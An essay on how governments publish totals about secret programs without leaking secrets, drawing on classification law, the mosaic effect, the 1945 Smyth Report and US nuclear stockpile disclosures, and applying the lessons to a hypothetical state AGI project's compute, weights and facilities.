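# Publishing the Scale of a Secret Program Without Giving Away Its Secrets

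## How totals can inform the public and leak secrets

Governments sometimes publish the size of a secret program without revealing how it works. They may disclose how many nuclear warheads the country holds, what its intelligence agencies cost, or how many people those agencies watch. The managers of a state AGI project, a government-run or government-controlled effort to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, would have to decide whether to do the same. They would have spending, computers, staff and test results to count. They would also have much to hide, because a thief who reached the right files could steal the finished system.

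Citizens who do not know a secret program's size cannot tell whether it costs too much or has doubled since the last election. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter of Arvin Quist's manual on American secrecy rules, describes a conflict between government secrets and the right of citizens to know enough to take part in government. Another chapter, *Declassifying Classified Information*, reports that the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the nuclear program after the Second World War, recognized this need in 1950. The commissioners argued that people in a democracy must be able to judge their officials, and that officials should withhold facts about "a public enterprise of such magnitude" only for sound reasons of defense. Yet the commission wanted to keep weapons production and stockpiles secret, and citizens would have learned the most about the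 program's size from those figures.

The commissioners had reason to be cautious. A total of this kind is an aggregate, a single figure that sums or counts many items without describing any of them, but an outsider can sometimes use it to work out the individual items.

### Classification and the rule on compilations

Quist's *Introduction to Classification* explains that a government classifies information by labeling it, for example as "Secret," and restricting who may see it. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) notes that the U.S. rules come almost entirely from presidential orders. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official may classify a fact only if its release could reasonably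 be expected to damage national security and the official can "identify or describe" that damage. Officials may not classify a fact to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency or to prevent embarrassment. They must also set a date for its release, normally within 25 years.

Harper points out that the last government-wide count of classification decisions covers 2017, when agencies made 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone carries an existing secret into a new document. The overseers then stopped reporting the count because the agencies' data were too poor to use. Nobody outside the government can now say with confidence whether it is making more secrets or fewer.

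Section 1.7(e) of the 2009 order bears directly on totals. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal a further association or relationship that meets the ordinary test for classification and that no single fact reveals.

Quist thinks it is usually a mistake to classify a list of unclassified items. In *Classification of Compilations of Information* he argues that an adversary who can obtain the items can also compile the list, so if the whole needs protecting, officials must protect at least some of the items. He borrows a puzzle from a 1982 article, which supposes that the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, and asks whether a list of 23 silos, or of 499, would be classified. A similar question reached the courts when a newspaper reporter asked the US Army for the readiness ratings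 of all 168 of its major combat units, at a time when an Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified. The trial court ordered release, partly because different people could have asked for the units' ratings one at a time. In 1982 an appeals court reversed the order, deferring to generals who swore that the Army had always treated the ratings as secret. By then the Army had rewritten its regulation to classify each unit's ratings too, which is roughly the fix Quist recommends.

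Atomic officials had reached the same remedy by 1959. A bulletin from that year, which Quist reprints, warned that single production or shipping records show trivial quantities, but that enough of them together give totals important to the program. It called for classifying enough of the records that nobody could work out the totals. A state that publishes a total and hides the items has the opposite problem, but Quist's working rule still applies. Before releasing anything, the state should assume a reader who is expert in the field and knows everything already released, because a total that is harmless on its own may reveal a secret to that reader.

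Learning a secret by combining facts that are each harmless alone is known as the mosaic effect. In a 1978 appeals court opinion, *Halkin v. Helms*, the judges called modern intelligence gathering "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jameel Jaffer (2010) accepts this as a description but observes that government lawyers usually offer it as an argument for secrecy. That argument has no natural limit, because any fact might combine with another that an enemy happens to hold. The remedy is to make officials specify which published figure, combined with which other record, reveals what. The court did something close to this in another 1978 case, over a list of National Security Council study titles. It let the government withhold even the unclassified titles because the list was in chronological order, and a foreign analyst could have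 inferred from it what worried Washington and when. It left the requester free to ask again for the titles in scrambled order.

### Scale, technique and three kinds of AI secret

Most published totals are scale facts, which describe how large, costly, active or capable a program is. Technique facts describe how the program achieves its results, and would help someone copy them. The physicist Louis Ridenour drew a related distinction for a Senate committee in 1946, which Quist retells in *Subjective and Objective Secrets*. No one else can find out a number that Ridenour thinks of and keeps to himself, but others can measure the critical mass of uranium-235 even if he keeps it secret, so his silence only makes them do the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had told Congress much the same about the engineering problems in 1945. He said other nations could solve them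 with enough money, labor and time, so secrecy was "merely a case of relative speed."

A count of warheads looks like Ridenour's private number, and a method for purifying metal looks like his critical mass. The line between scale and technique blurs all the same, because the bare fact that something can be done is useful to a rival. Quist treats the bombing of Hiroshima as the first great declassification of atomic information. It showed every government that a fission weapon worked, so that others could spend on the same goal without fearing that it was impossible. Nagasaki showed that plutonium would serve as well as enriched uranium. (The Smyth Report, the official account of the project that the US government released days later, went a good deal further.)

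In AI, one of the most natural numbers to publish can also reveal secrets. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A project that announces a model's compute reveals the model's scale. If it also announces how capable the model is, rivals learn roughly how much compute that capability takes. And if a company elsewhere needed five times the compute for an equally capable model, rivals learn that a better method exists and about how much better it is, but not what the method is.

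An AI project has three kinds of secret to protect. The first is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. They combine the drawbacks of both of Ridenour's examples, because a thief can run them without understanding them, and a government cannot change them after a theft the way it might change the date of an invasion. The second is methods, such as training recipes and data preparation, which a rival may steal or discover independently. The third is the project's circumstances, meaning where the computers are, who works on them, and how the guards and networks operate. Executive Order 13526 also covers these, since it lets officials classify the vulnerabilities of installations and of "protection services."

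A release can lead to theft, copying or strategic reaction, and these harms do not correspond neatly to the kinds of secret. Theft means taking the work itself, above all the weights, and facts about circumstances help a thief most because they show where to break in and whom to bribe. Copying means rebuilding the work independently, which facts about technique make easier. Strategic reaction means that a rival changes its plans without stealing or copying anything. Even a bare total can provoke a rival to speed up its own program, hide it better, prepare sabotage or come to the negotiating table.

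Officials probably guard numbers that wouldn't help anyone steal or copy a technology because they worry about how rivals would react. Nobody can learn to build a bomb from a stockpile count. Yet the committee under the chemist Richard Tolman that drew up the first American declassification rules, in 1945 and 1946, put production capacity and the bomb stockpile in its most guarded class. This information was to be released only after a real reduction in the threat of atomic war, a condition that concerned rivals' intentions rather than their knowledge of physics. Governments may also want rivals to react. Analysts at CSBA, a Washington defense think tank, discuss deliberately revealing classified capabilities so that a competitor spends its money on defenses and countermeasures. Whether a published AI total would calm or alarm a rival depends on the rival and the number.

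### Three routes from a total to a secret

A hypothetical project reports its training compute once a year but never describes an individual training run, the long calculation that produces a model's weights. Its first report gives a total of 3 × 10^27 FLOP over three runs.

The simplest way to infer a secret from a total is to divide it. If three runs used 3 × 10^27 FLOP in total, they averaged 10^27 each. The actual runs may have been very unequal, say 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, so the average may not be close to any of them. But the largest run must have used at least 10^27 FLOP and less than 3 × 10^27, and that range may be narrow enough for a rival setting its own budget.

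A year later the second report gives a running total of 8 × 10^27 FLOP, with one run added. Subtracting the first report's total from the second's shows that the new run used exactly 5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is differencing, learning about one item by subtracting one published total from another. Neither report contains the size of any run, and an official who reviewed the second without comparing it to the first would see nothing wrong. An item's protection depends on how many others changed along with it. If the project had added two runs, an outsider would have learned only their sum. If only one run is new, a total over a hundred runs hides its size no better than a total over four.

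Matching combines a published figure with an outside record. Suppose the project also tells taxpayers that it uses 8.8 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average of about 1,000 megawatts. If a power company has filed a contract with its regulator to supply 1,000 megawatts to an unnamed customer in one county, an outsider can make a good guess at where the computers are. *Classification of Associations of Information*, another chapter from Quist, covers the general case, in which officials classify a harmless fact because its link to another fact reveals a secret.

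An outsider can also combine these routes. If engineers estimate that a site of that power can sustain 5 × 10^20 operations a second, the run found by differencing would have taken 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Anyone who knows when the site started up can then guess when the new model was ready. The outsider learns a size, a place and a date, but not the weights or the training recipe. The place, which came from the figure that looked least technical, is the most dangerous of the three because it helps a thief or a saboteur.

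A project can guard against division and differencing by checking its own past releases. Matching is harder to prevent because the other data is held by someone else, such as a power company, a land registry or a satellite firm. Some of these facts may not be worth guarding. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* lists practices from fifty years of nuclear secrecy, including a rule against classifying what nobody can protect, such as features that an observer can see.

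### Tools and questions

Officials have four common tools for limiting such leaks:

- They can publish totals only, with no breakdown. This works best when many items enter and leave the total between releases.
- They can publish a band, a range such as 0 to 499 that contains the true figure, so that subtracting one release from the next gives only another range. American law already uses bands for some surveillance figures.
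- They can delay. A delay suits facts that go stale, such as where a team was working two years ago, and does little for methods, because a technique that works goes on working.
- They can answer yes or no. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that a developer tests for and reports as reached or not.

None of these is a guarantee, and mathematicians have proved that enough accurate totals will expose the records beneath them.

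A yes or no also tells the public little if the threshold itself is secret. In June 2026, for example, President Trump signed an order that told several agencies to develop a classified way of testing how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The agencies also had to choose a threshold, and any model that crosses it counts as a "covered frontier model." *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges a fair reason for the secrecy, which is that adversaries who could study the test might work out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the companies will presumably learn their own scores while the public, outside researchers and many of the people who defend critical infrastructure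 learn nothing, and that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Publishing a description of the threshold while withholding the test questions would meet much of that complaint, though an adversary might still learn something from how high the threshold is.

Four questions apply to each of the cases below, which run from 1945 to 2026. What came out, on purpose or by accident? What could outsiders infer from it, including things officials had not meant to reveal? What could the public do with the figure that it could not do before, such as argue over a budget or catch an official in a false statement? Did the release last, or did a later government stop it? The last question is easy to neglect because a lapsed release seldom gets the attention that a new one does. For example, the government-wide count of classification decisions stopped after 2017, and as of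 2026 nothing has replaced it.

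## The Smyth Report of 1945

In the earliest of these cases, the US government published a book. On 12 August 1945, three days after the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, American newspapers reported that the War Department had released a history of the project that built the bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, the chairman of Princeton's physics department, had written it. Its title was *A General Account of the Development of Methods of Using Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, but readers soon called it "the Smyth Report." The long title was supposed to be the subtitle. Smyth explained in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* in 1962 that officials thought the real title, *Atomic Bombs*, was too revealing to print in advance. They planned to add it with a rubber stamp at the last moment but never did.

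In *The Smyth Report*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2017) writes that he knows of no other government that released a concise history of a secret weapon within days of first using it. Most of the 1945 report is about technique, so the officials in charge had to decide fact by fact how much of a technique to reveal, rather than publish one figure and withhold everything else.

### How the book came about

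Smyth remembered raising the idea of a report in the autumn of 1943, while working at the project's Chicago laboratory. He talked first to the physicist Arthur Compton and then to James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, and General Groves joined the discussion. In March 1944 they asked Smyth to write the report. *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025) dates the commission to early 1945, but Smyth's recollection fits the letters Bush and Conant exchanged in March 1944, which Wellerstein reproduces.

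In September 1944, Bush and Conant wrote to the Secretary of War that once the country had used the bomb, the government would have to publish "a rather detailed history" containing the essential scientific facts and crediting the scientists by name. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know* reprints part of their letter.

Smyth first wrote the history as fully as he could and expected to cut it later. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, then went through the final draft paragraph by paragraph to check that Smyth's orders justified everything in it. Because British scientists had worked on the project, Groves also needed British consent. James Chadwick, who led the British group, did not at first understand why the Americans wanted to publish it. He later accepted the idea, and estimated that the book would save a foreign government no more than three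 months.

On 6 August, President Truman told the public that the government did not intend to divulge the technical processes of production (*Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy*). Three days later he met his advisers and gave the book final approval. The War Department released copies to the press on 11 August for the next day's papers.

### Two arguments for one book

In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the title of the Princeton edition, Smyth (1945) wrote that citizens are ultimately responsible for national policy and can discharge that responsibility wisely "only if they are informed." But he did not expect the average citizen to follow the physics, so he wrote for engineers and scientists, who could explain to everyone else what atomic bombs might do.

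Groves wrote in the foreword that the report contained all the scientific information the government could safely release, and he warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without authorization faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

Wellerstein calls the first the scientists' argument and the second the military argument, which was about controlling what people said. Some 500,000 people had worked on the project, and after Hiroshima reporters, neighbors and politicians would question them. Groves feared that if each worker had to guess what was safe to say, the secrets would escape through many small leaks. With the report, former workers could look up a subject and discuss it if Smyth had covered it. Anything he had left out was still secret.

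Groves could have listed what was secret, but such a list would have been a guide for spies. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who helped run the later declassification program, made the general point in *Physics Today* in 1950 that officials cannot accurately define what must stay secret without revealing some of it. A list of what people may say avoids this problem.

Groves also asked Smyth to name more people. According to *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012), he worried that scientists and contractors who felt cheated of credit would reveal secrets when they claimed it after the war. Bush and Conant had also wanted to credit individuals, but as a matter of fairness.

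Smyth found it curious that people who wanted to release as much as possible and people who wanted to release as little as possible had both asked for the same book. His 1962 article suggests why they could agree. Some of what he left out, he wrote, was "of enormous value to men trying to build atomic weapons" and of little use to anyone who only wanted to understand the project's range and scope. Groves could withhold such facts without making the book less useful to citizens. The agreement came under strain over facts that both citizens and bomb-builders wanted, the most important being which ways of making bomb material had worked.

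### The release rules

Groves sent Smyth a set of rules in a letter of 21 May 1945. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, reprints them. They come in three pairs:

1. The fact is important to a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or it is of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists already know it, or they could deduce or guess it from what they know together with the news that the project succeeded.
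3. It has no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, or a small group of competent scientists could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. The group is 15 people, of whom no more than five are senior.

The first pair of criteria requires a reason to publish. Today's executive order on classification makes officials justify secrecy, but in Groves's project everything was secret from the moment someone learned it, and even a harmless fact stayed secret unless publishing it served a purpose.

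The second pair assumes the public knows that the bomb worked, as it would by the time anyone read the book. Outsiders can then guess more, because a physicist who knows that a bomb has exploded can discard every theory under which it would have fizzled.

The third pair concerns how much work a rival would need to find a fact alone. Groves and his advisers set the limit at 15 people working for a year in a college laboratory. The laboratory matters as much as the number of people, because no college had a large reactor or a supply of plutonium. A fact that scientists could learn only with these failed the test, however simple it was to state.

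How the pairs fit together is less clear. Quist reads the rules as requiring a fact to satisfy one condition from each pair. But the text he reprints joins the second pair to the third with "or," and Wellerstein's summary follows that looser reading. The two readings give different results for a useful number that no outsider yet knew but that a good college laboratory could measure in six months. Smyth had to leave it out under Quist's reading but could print it under Wellerstein's. Smyth did leave out nearly all the numerical constants, but he had decided to do that by February, before Groves sent the rules, so his choice does not show which reading is right.

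On either reading, the reviewers applied the rules to one fact at a time. Twenty facts that each passed the 15-scientist test could together save a rival as much as 300 years of scientists' labor. The saving in calendar time would be smaller, since a rich government can run twenty laboratories at once. Chadwick guessed that the whole book would save a rival three months, well below the year that Groves would tolerate for a single fact. Nobody seems to have estimated more carefully how much the facts together would help a rival.

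### What passed and what the reviewers cut

Basic nuclear physics was easily cleared for publication. So were the organization of the project, from the early committees to the wartime laboratories, and a general account of how the two bomb materials, uranium-235 and plutonium, were produced. The published book has three chapters on the plutonium work and one each on gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, two ways of separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. The chapter on the bomb itself explains critical mass and a few other elementary ideas, and describes the simpler of the two bomb designs so vaguely that Wellerstein hardly counts it.

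The Los Alamos chapter lost the most material. On 1 February 1945, Smyth sent a draft, already without the constants, to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director. In April he wrote again to explain that Groves also wanted to leave out all discussion of ordnance, the engineering that brings the material together fast enough to explode. Smyth could state the problem but not describe how anyone had tried to solve it. This cut from the book all mention of implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. Most of Oppenheimer's many corrections to the draft concerned passages that the reviewers then removed. The published chapter covers little after April 1943.

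Groves also wanted to drop the metallurgy and a good deal of the chemistry, reasoning that an average scientist could not do this work without materials that were impossible to get. This was an earlier version of the college-laboratory test. Smyth told Oppenheimer that he was "not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied." The plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, had used a fifth of the project's resources but got two paragraphs in the report, by Wellerstein's count.

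These cuts left readers with a lopsided idea of who had built the bomb, and chemists and metallurgists wrote Smyth angry letters for years. Graham goes further and calls the book a misinformation campaign meant to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. The physicist Frank von Hippel replied in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that its contents were accurate. The record supports von Hippel on intent. Bush and Conant wanted the essential facts out, and Smyth admits in his preface that secrecy had affected both the detail and "general emphasis" of the account. Wellerstein attributes the emphasis partly to the physicists who dominated the project's leadership and naturally thought of the bomb as physics. But Graham has a point about the effect, because a reader could finish an accurate book believing that the hard part was the physics, when much of the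 difficulty lay in the chemistry and engineering that the reviewers had removed.

### The sentence about reactor poisoning

The reviewers approved a sentence about reactor poisoning and later had second thoughts. A reactor, which the project called a pile, runs on a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, and the reaction continues only if on average at least one of them splits another nucleus. The fragments of the split nuclei stay in the fuel, and some absorb neutrons. Physicists call this poisoning, and enough of it stops the reactor.

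The Army's first edition, lithographed for the August release, explained reactor poisoning in general terms and added that, despite much preliminary study, an unforeseen effect of this kind "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles." Groves had considered this a borderline secret but allowed it. The Princeton University Press edition, published in September, omitted the sentence.

The Soviet edition, published in Moscow in early 1946, claimed to follow the Princeton text, but it included word for word the sentence on reactor poisoning that the Princeton edition had omitted. In September 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the versions and reported to H. A. Fidler, a declassification official. He concluded that at least one Soviet technical reader had gone through the book in great detail, using more than one edition, and that the United States should stop hoping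 the Soviets had overlooked the sensitive passages. The information about poisoning, he wrote, "most certainly has been compromised."

Removing the sentence probably made matters worse. Readers in Moscow could compare the editions and find, among dozens of trivial differences such as first names in place of initials, one technical statement that someone in Washington had wanted withdrawn. This is a kind of differencing, applied to words instead of totals. One owner of several printings compared them and reports that the British government's 1945 edition and a 1947 American government reprint both kept the sentence.

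In 1962 Smyth listed the "anomalous xenon absorption cross section" that nearly stopped the Hanford plant among the major secrets he had not disclosed. This cross section measures how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons, and one form of xenon produced by fission absorbs them far more readily than anyone had expected. Smyth's claim and the Army edition can both be right despite their apparent conflict, because the Army edition disclosed that fission products had caused a problem nearly fatal to a large reactor, but did not name xenon or give the cross section.

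The withheld half was more valuable, but the published half was also useful. A designer who knows that some unidentified fragment will absorb neutrons can leave room in the reactor for extra fuel and start testing the fragments before the reactor is built, instead of after it has stalled. The sentence should also have failed the project's own rules, because it described the effect as unforeseen, which meant competent scientists had not guessed it, and because nobody could have found it at Hanford's scale in a college laboratory. Kramish showed that Soviet readers had the sentence and were reading closely, but not that any Soviet engineer changed a design because of it.

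### Whether the book helped the Soviet Union

Complaints began within weeks. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the project, told a House committee in October 1945 that using the bomb had given away half of the scientific secrets and that the Smyth Report had given away half of the rest. By his reckoning, only engineering know-how remained. Szilard was also quarrelling with Groves at the time, and Wellerstein thinks he attacked the book mainly to attack Groves. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, called the release a serious breach of security, though an authorized one. Eisenhower said, with Smyth in the room, that the book gave away "too many details, to no useful purpose." One of his objections was that it gave the exact locations of the production plants, which could help saboteurs.

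In his 1962 defense, Smyth began with what physicists knew before the American project started. They knew that neutrons split uranium, that the splitting releases more neutrons, and that uranium-235 splits more readily than the common isotope. They also understood the principles of every separation process the project later used. Until Hiroshima, they did not know whether this knowledge could produce a practical weapon. "This was the great disclosure," Smyth wrote, "an atomic bomb could be made." After that, he argued, secrecy could only delay others.

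Groves, who agreed with Szilard on little else, had told the same House committee that the explosion revealed more than anything else could. His project had spent almost two billion dollars and three years without knowing whether the bomb would work. The same argument applies to any program whose existence depends on an open question. A company that announces a new AI ability, for example, may show its rivals that the ability is possible. The argument shows that the explosion was a larger leak than the book in August 1945, but the book may still have revealed a lot.

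The Soviet government valued the Smyth Report. Translators had the Russian text in type by mid-November 1945, and a state publishing house printed about 30,000 copies, which went to scientists and engineers across the atomic program. Soviet scientists sometimes consulted it when they ran into obstacles, to see how the Americans had dealt with them. A copy reached a labor camp, where Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had it for two nights and later lectured on it to his cellmates.

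The Soviets also had spies. Von Hippel, citing Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), writes that Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall supplied the implosion design of the Nagasaki bomb, and that the Soviet designers tested it before their own because they feared execution if the first test failed. The Smyth Report could not have given them this design, since Smyth's reviewers had cut implosion entirely. Smyth wrote that learning about the spies removed any remaining doubt he had about publishing.

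Espionage is a good reason to think that the book made little difference to the Soviet bomb design. This reasoning is weaker for the rest of the Soviet program, because a government can show stolen documents only to a few trusted people but can give a printed book to thousands of engineers. It also doesn't apply to countries that had no spies at Los Alamos. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear program, called the details in the book "invaluable for any country launching into atomic work," although he too thought that the Americans had been wise to publish. The officials who approved the release in August 1945 did not know about Fuchs and Hall, so espionage cannot justify their decision, even if it made the release less harmful.

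Smyth's other comparison is with the hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union built quickly even though the United States had released no official information about it. By then, though, the Soviets had reactors, bomb factories and a team that had already exploded an atomic bomb, so their speed is little evidence of how much a general guide helped people who were just starting. Smyth thought nobody could say how much any country had relied on American publications, but guessed that continued secrecy might have delayed others by a few months or even a year or two.

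### The overall picture as a roadmap

Groves guarded the details but was fairly relaxed about the larger picture, including which methods of making bomb material had worked and roughly how. Some of his contemporaries thought he should have done the opposite, because a government starting such a program has to choose which methods to fund, and once it has chosen correctly, its engineers will work out the details as they go.

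Harold Urey, the Nobel laureate who had run much of the uranium separation, told a Senate committee in late 1945 that the Americans "had to feel our way along," setting up many alternative methods and discarding many lines of research, whereas any other country could now move with confidence. Suppose a government has five plausible methods, two of which work, and can try only two. If it chooses at random, it has a one in ten chance of picking both working methods. A book that identifies those two methods removes the guesswork, even if it contains no engineering drawings.

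An episode at the University of Pennsylvania suggests that outsiders could work out withheld details from the Smyth Report. A group of physicists there, who had worked on radar and sonar but not on the bomb, held seminars on the physics behind the report and turned their notes into a textbook. They submitted it in 1946, but security concerns held it up until 1948, and officials persuaded the group to drop its discussion of implosion, one of the most sensitive subjects and one that Smyth had never mentioned. Mark Goodman, whose father was the group's youngest member, tells the story in a letter responding to Graham. He does not say how much the group got right or where they got the idea of implosion. Still, within about a year, a handful of university physicists had arrived at the subject that Groves most wanted to hide.

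Groves's supporters replied that the larger picture would come out whatever he did, because half a million people had worked on the project and its factories were enormous. Von Hippel describes the line between what the book disclosed and withheld as a judgment that the government could not keep the basic facts about those factories secret. *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI), records that officials believed releasing selected facts would make the most sensitive ones easier to keep secret. Smyth adds that a country that knew the route to a bomb would still need an enormous engineering and industrial effort to build one.

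The reply is good but incomplete. Even if the facts were bound to leak, they would have leaked as rumors mixed with errors, and a foreign government would have had to decide which rumors to spend money on. With the US Army's account, it no longer had to guess. The government's own advisers also soon declined to use the reply's reasoning. Quist reports that in November 1945, three months after the Smyth Report, Tolman's declassification committee considered making "information that cannot be kept secret" a ground for release and rejected the idea. The committee also advised against circulating its complete list of secret and releasable topics, because the list gave an overall picture of the project.

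So the book probably saved other countries some time. Plausible estimates run from Chadwick's three months to Smyth's year or two, though both men had a stake in the decision. The benefit of the boundary Groves got in exchange is harder to measure. Smyth believed events had proved it worthwhile, but he didn't count the leaks it prevented, and nobody can observe the leaks that would have happened without it.

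### What the public did with it, and how long it lasted

The Princeton University Press edition of the Smyth Report was on the *New York Times* bestseller list from October 1945 to January 1946 and eventually sold nearly 127,000 copies. Anyone was free to reprint the report, and publishers abroad brought out translations in some 40 languages.

Smyth credits the report with two public debates. One, about who should control atomic energy at home, ended with the 1946 law that created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The other was about international control of atomic weapons, which failed as policy but which Smyth thought had been worth discussing. He found it hard to see how either debate could have happened with less information. That is his opinion of his own book, and a citizen could have had a view on civilian control without knowing anything about separating uranium. The report may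 have mattered more to the scientists who campaigned for civilian control, since they could repeat what was in it without going to prison. When leading members of the project met in Chicago soon after the release to discuss what they could say, they could be sure only of what was in the report and a few other official statements. Wellerstein notes that Truman had ordered that nobody release anything new.

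The Smyth Report left out how many bombs the United States had and how fast it could make more, figures the government kept secret for decades.

No later government tried to withdraw the book, which would have had little point because copies had reached Moscow by the autumn of 1945. It stayed in print until 1973. Groves's boundary was replaced much sooner. Scientists wanted to publish their wartime research and contractors wanted their reports released, and Manley writes that limiting everyone to the contents of one book was neither desirable nor feasible. By the end of March 1946 Tolman's committee had supplied a detailed guide to replace the boundary, and reviewers used it to release about 500 documents by the end of the year. The committee kept the idea of the 15 scientists but dropped the numbers. A fact that was "readily obtainable by theory or minor experimentation" was more likely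 to be released, and the reviewers decided what counted as minor.

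## The size of the US nuclear stockpile

The Smyth Report left out the number of American bombs, and for almost 65 years afterwards no administration published the current figure. On 3 May 2010, the Pentagon announced that the US stockpile had stood at 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009. Its fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), also listed the total at the end of every fiscal year since 1962. The totals up to 1961 were already public, so anyone could now follow the arsenal from two bombs in 1945 to a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967, and then down to 22,217 in 1989, when the Berlin Wall fell. A second table listed how many warheads the Energy Department had dismantled each year since 1994, 8,748 in all. The Pentagon added that the number of non-strategic weapons, roughly the shorter-range ones, had fallen by about 90 percent since 1991.

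The total included active warheads, which are ready or nearly ready for use, and inactive ones in storage. It left out retired warheads, which are intact but waiting for the Energy Department to dismantle them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Background Briefing on Declassification of U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (2010), the transcript of that day's press briefing, quotes an Energy official comparing a retired warhead to a car whose tires and battery nobody checks any more. Officials said there were "several thousand" retired warheads but would not be more exact. They also refused to give the split between active and inactive warheads, the number in Europe, the number that could be fired at a given moment, or the number of each type.

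In fiscal 2007 the stockpile fell by 2,144 warheads while the Energy Department dismantled only 545, so about 1,600 must have joined the queue of retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. When a reporter pressed for the size of the whole queue, a defense official said that adding 5,113 and several thousand gives "a number that you can pretty well calculate." Later releases allowed a better estimate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*, the government reported in 2024 that in September 2023 it had 3,748 warheads in the stockpile and about 2,000 in the queue, and that it had dismantled 12,088 since 1994. That means it dismantled 3,340 after September 2009. If it built no new warheads in the meantime, about 9,100 existed in 2009, of which some 4,000 were in the queue whose size officials withheld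 in 2010.

### Eighteen years of refusals

The warhead count belongs to a legal category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. Information can be removed from this category only if the Energy Department, which builds and dismantles the warheads, and the Defense Department, which would use them, both agree. According to a chronology in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Number of Nuclear Warheads in the U.S. Stockpile* (2000), the Energy Department proposed releasing the stockpile figures in 1992, and the Defense Department refused. That same year, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, showed a chart with stockpile totals at a congressional hearing. The numbers were still classified, but the press apparently didn't notice, Sheridan and Pincus (2010) report in *U.S. is expected to reveal size of nuclear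 stockpile*.

In 1994 the two departments compromised. They released yearly totals only up to 1961 because some of the types that entered service from 1962 onwards were still in use. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* marks the later totals "CLASSIFIED" but lists the number of warheads built and retired each year, so outsiders could closely estimate the missing totals for the mid-1960s. Adding the 18,848 warheads built from 1962 to 1967 to the 1961 total of 22,229 and subtracting the 10,072 retired gives 31,005 for 1967. The true figure, which the Pentagon released 16 years later, was 31,255. The estimates get worse for later years because the table leaves out production of types still in service, and the estimate for 1972 is about 1,500 too low.

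The Energy Department tried again in 1998, asking to release totals for only three more years, and the Pentagon refused that too. In May 2000 Eugene Habiger, the Energy Department's head of security and a retired general, proposed releasing all past, present and future totals, with breakdowns by purpose, delivery system and active or inactive status. He would have kept locations and specific types secret. The U.S. Department of Defense (2000) rejected the proposal in December, arguing that the figures would reveal the pace and scope of changes in the arsenal and could give away information about modernization, treaty compliance and negotiating positions. It added that with a smaller arsenal, such information was "directly relevant to the reconstitution of nuclear forces," meaning how fast the country could rebuild a larger one.

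These reasons concern what rivals would do if they knew the stockpile's size, not whether the number would help anyone build a bomb. In *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Secrecy And Confusion* (2008), Hans Kristensen, who estimates nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, described the Pentagon's worry. If the United States someday deployed only 1,000 warheads, Russia or China might secretly build up, and it would then matter a great deal whether they knew how many more the United States had in reserve. Kristensen replied that if he could estimate the stockpile, so could Russia and China, and that an error of 10 to 100 warheads would change nothing.

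The Pentagon was right that publishing the total reveals the size of the reserve. In *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010*, Norris and Kristensen (2010) estimated that 2,468 warheads were operational, based on the number of missiles, submarines and bombers and the likely load on each. Subtracting that from 5,113 leaves about 2,600 in reserve, a figure the Pentagon had just declined to give. But Kristensen's reply applies here too, since rivals could make the same estimate and also had spies and satellites.

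"We get blamed for a lot of stuff that's not our fault," an Energy Department official told the federation in 2010, complaining about secrecy decisions that other agencies had forced on the department.

### Dividing plutonium by warheads

By 2010 the Pentagon was willing to publish the size of the stockpile, but now the intelligence agencies objected. Sheridan and Pincus report that the agencies feared terrorists or governments seeking a bomb could use the count to figure out how much plutonium or uranium a weapon needs. The Energy Department had published an inventory of its plutonium in February 1996, which NRDC, an American environmental group that also tracked nuclear arsenals, used in its own accounts of the country's bomb materials. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, explained the fear that someone could divide the plutonium by the number of warheads. It reported that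 Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, had used this argument to keep the total out of the Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's statement of nuclear policy, in April.

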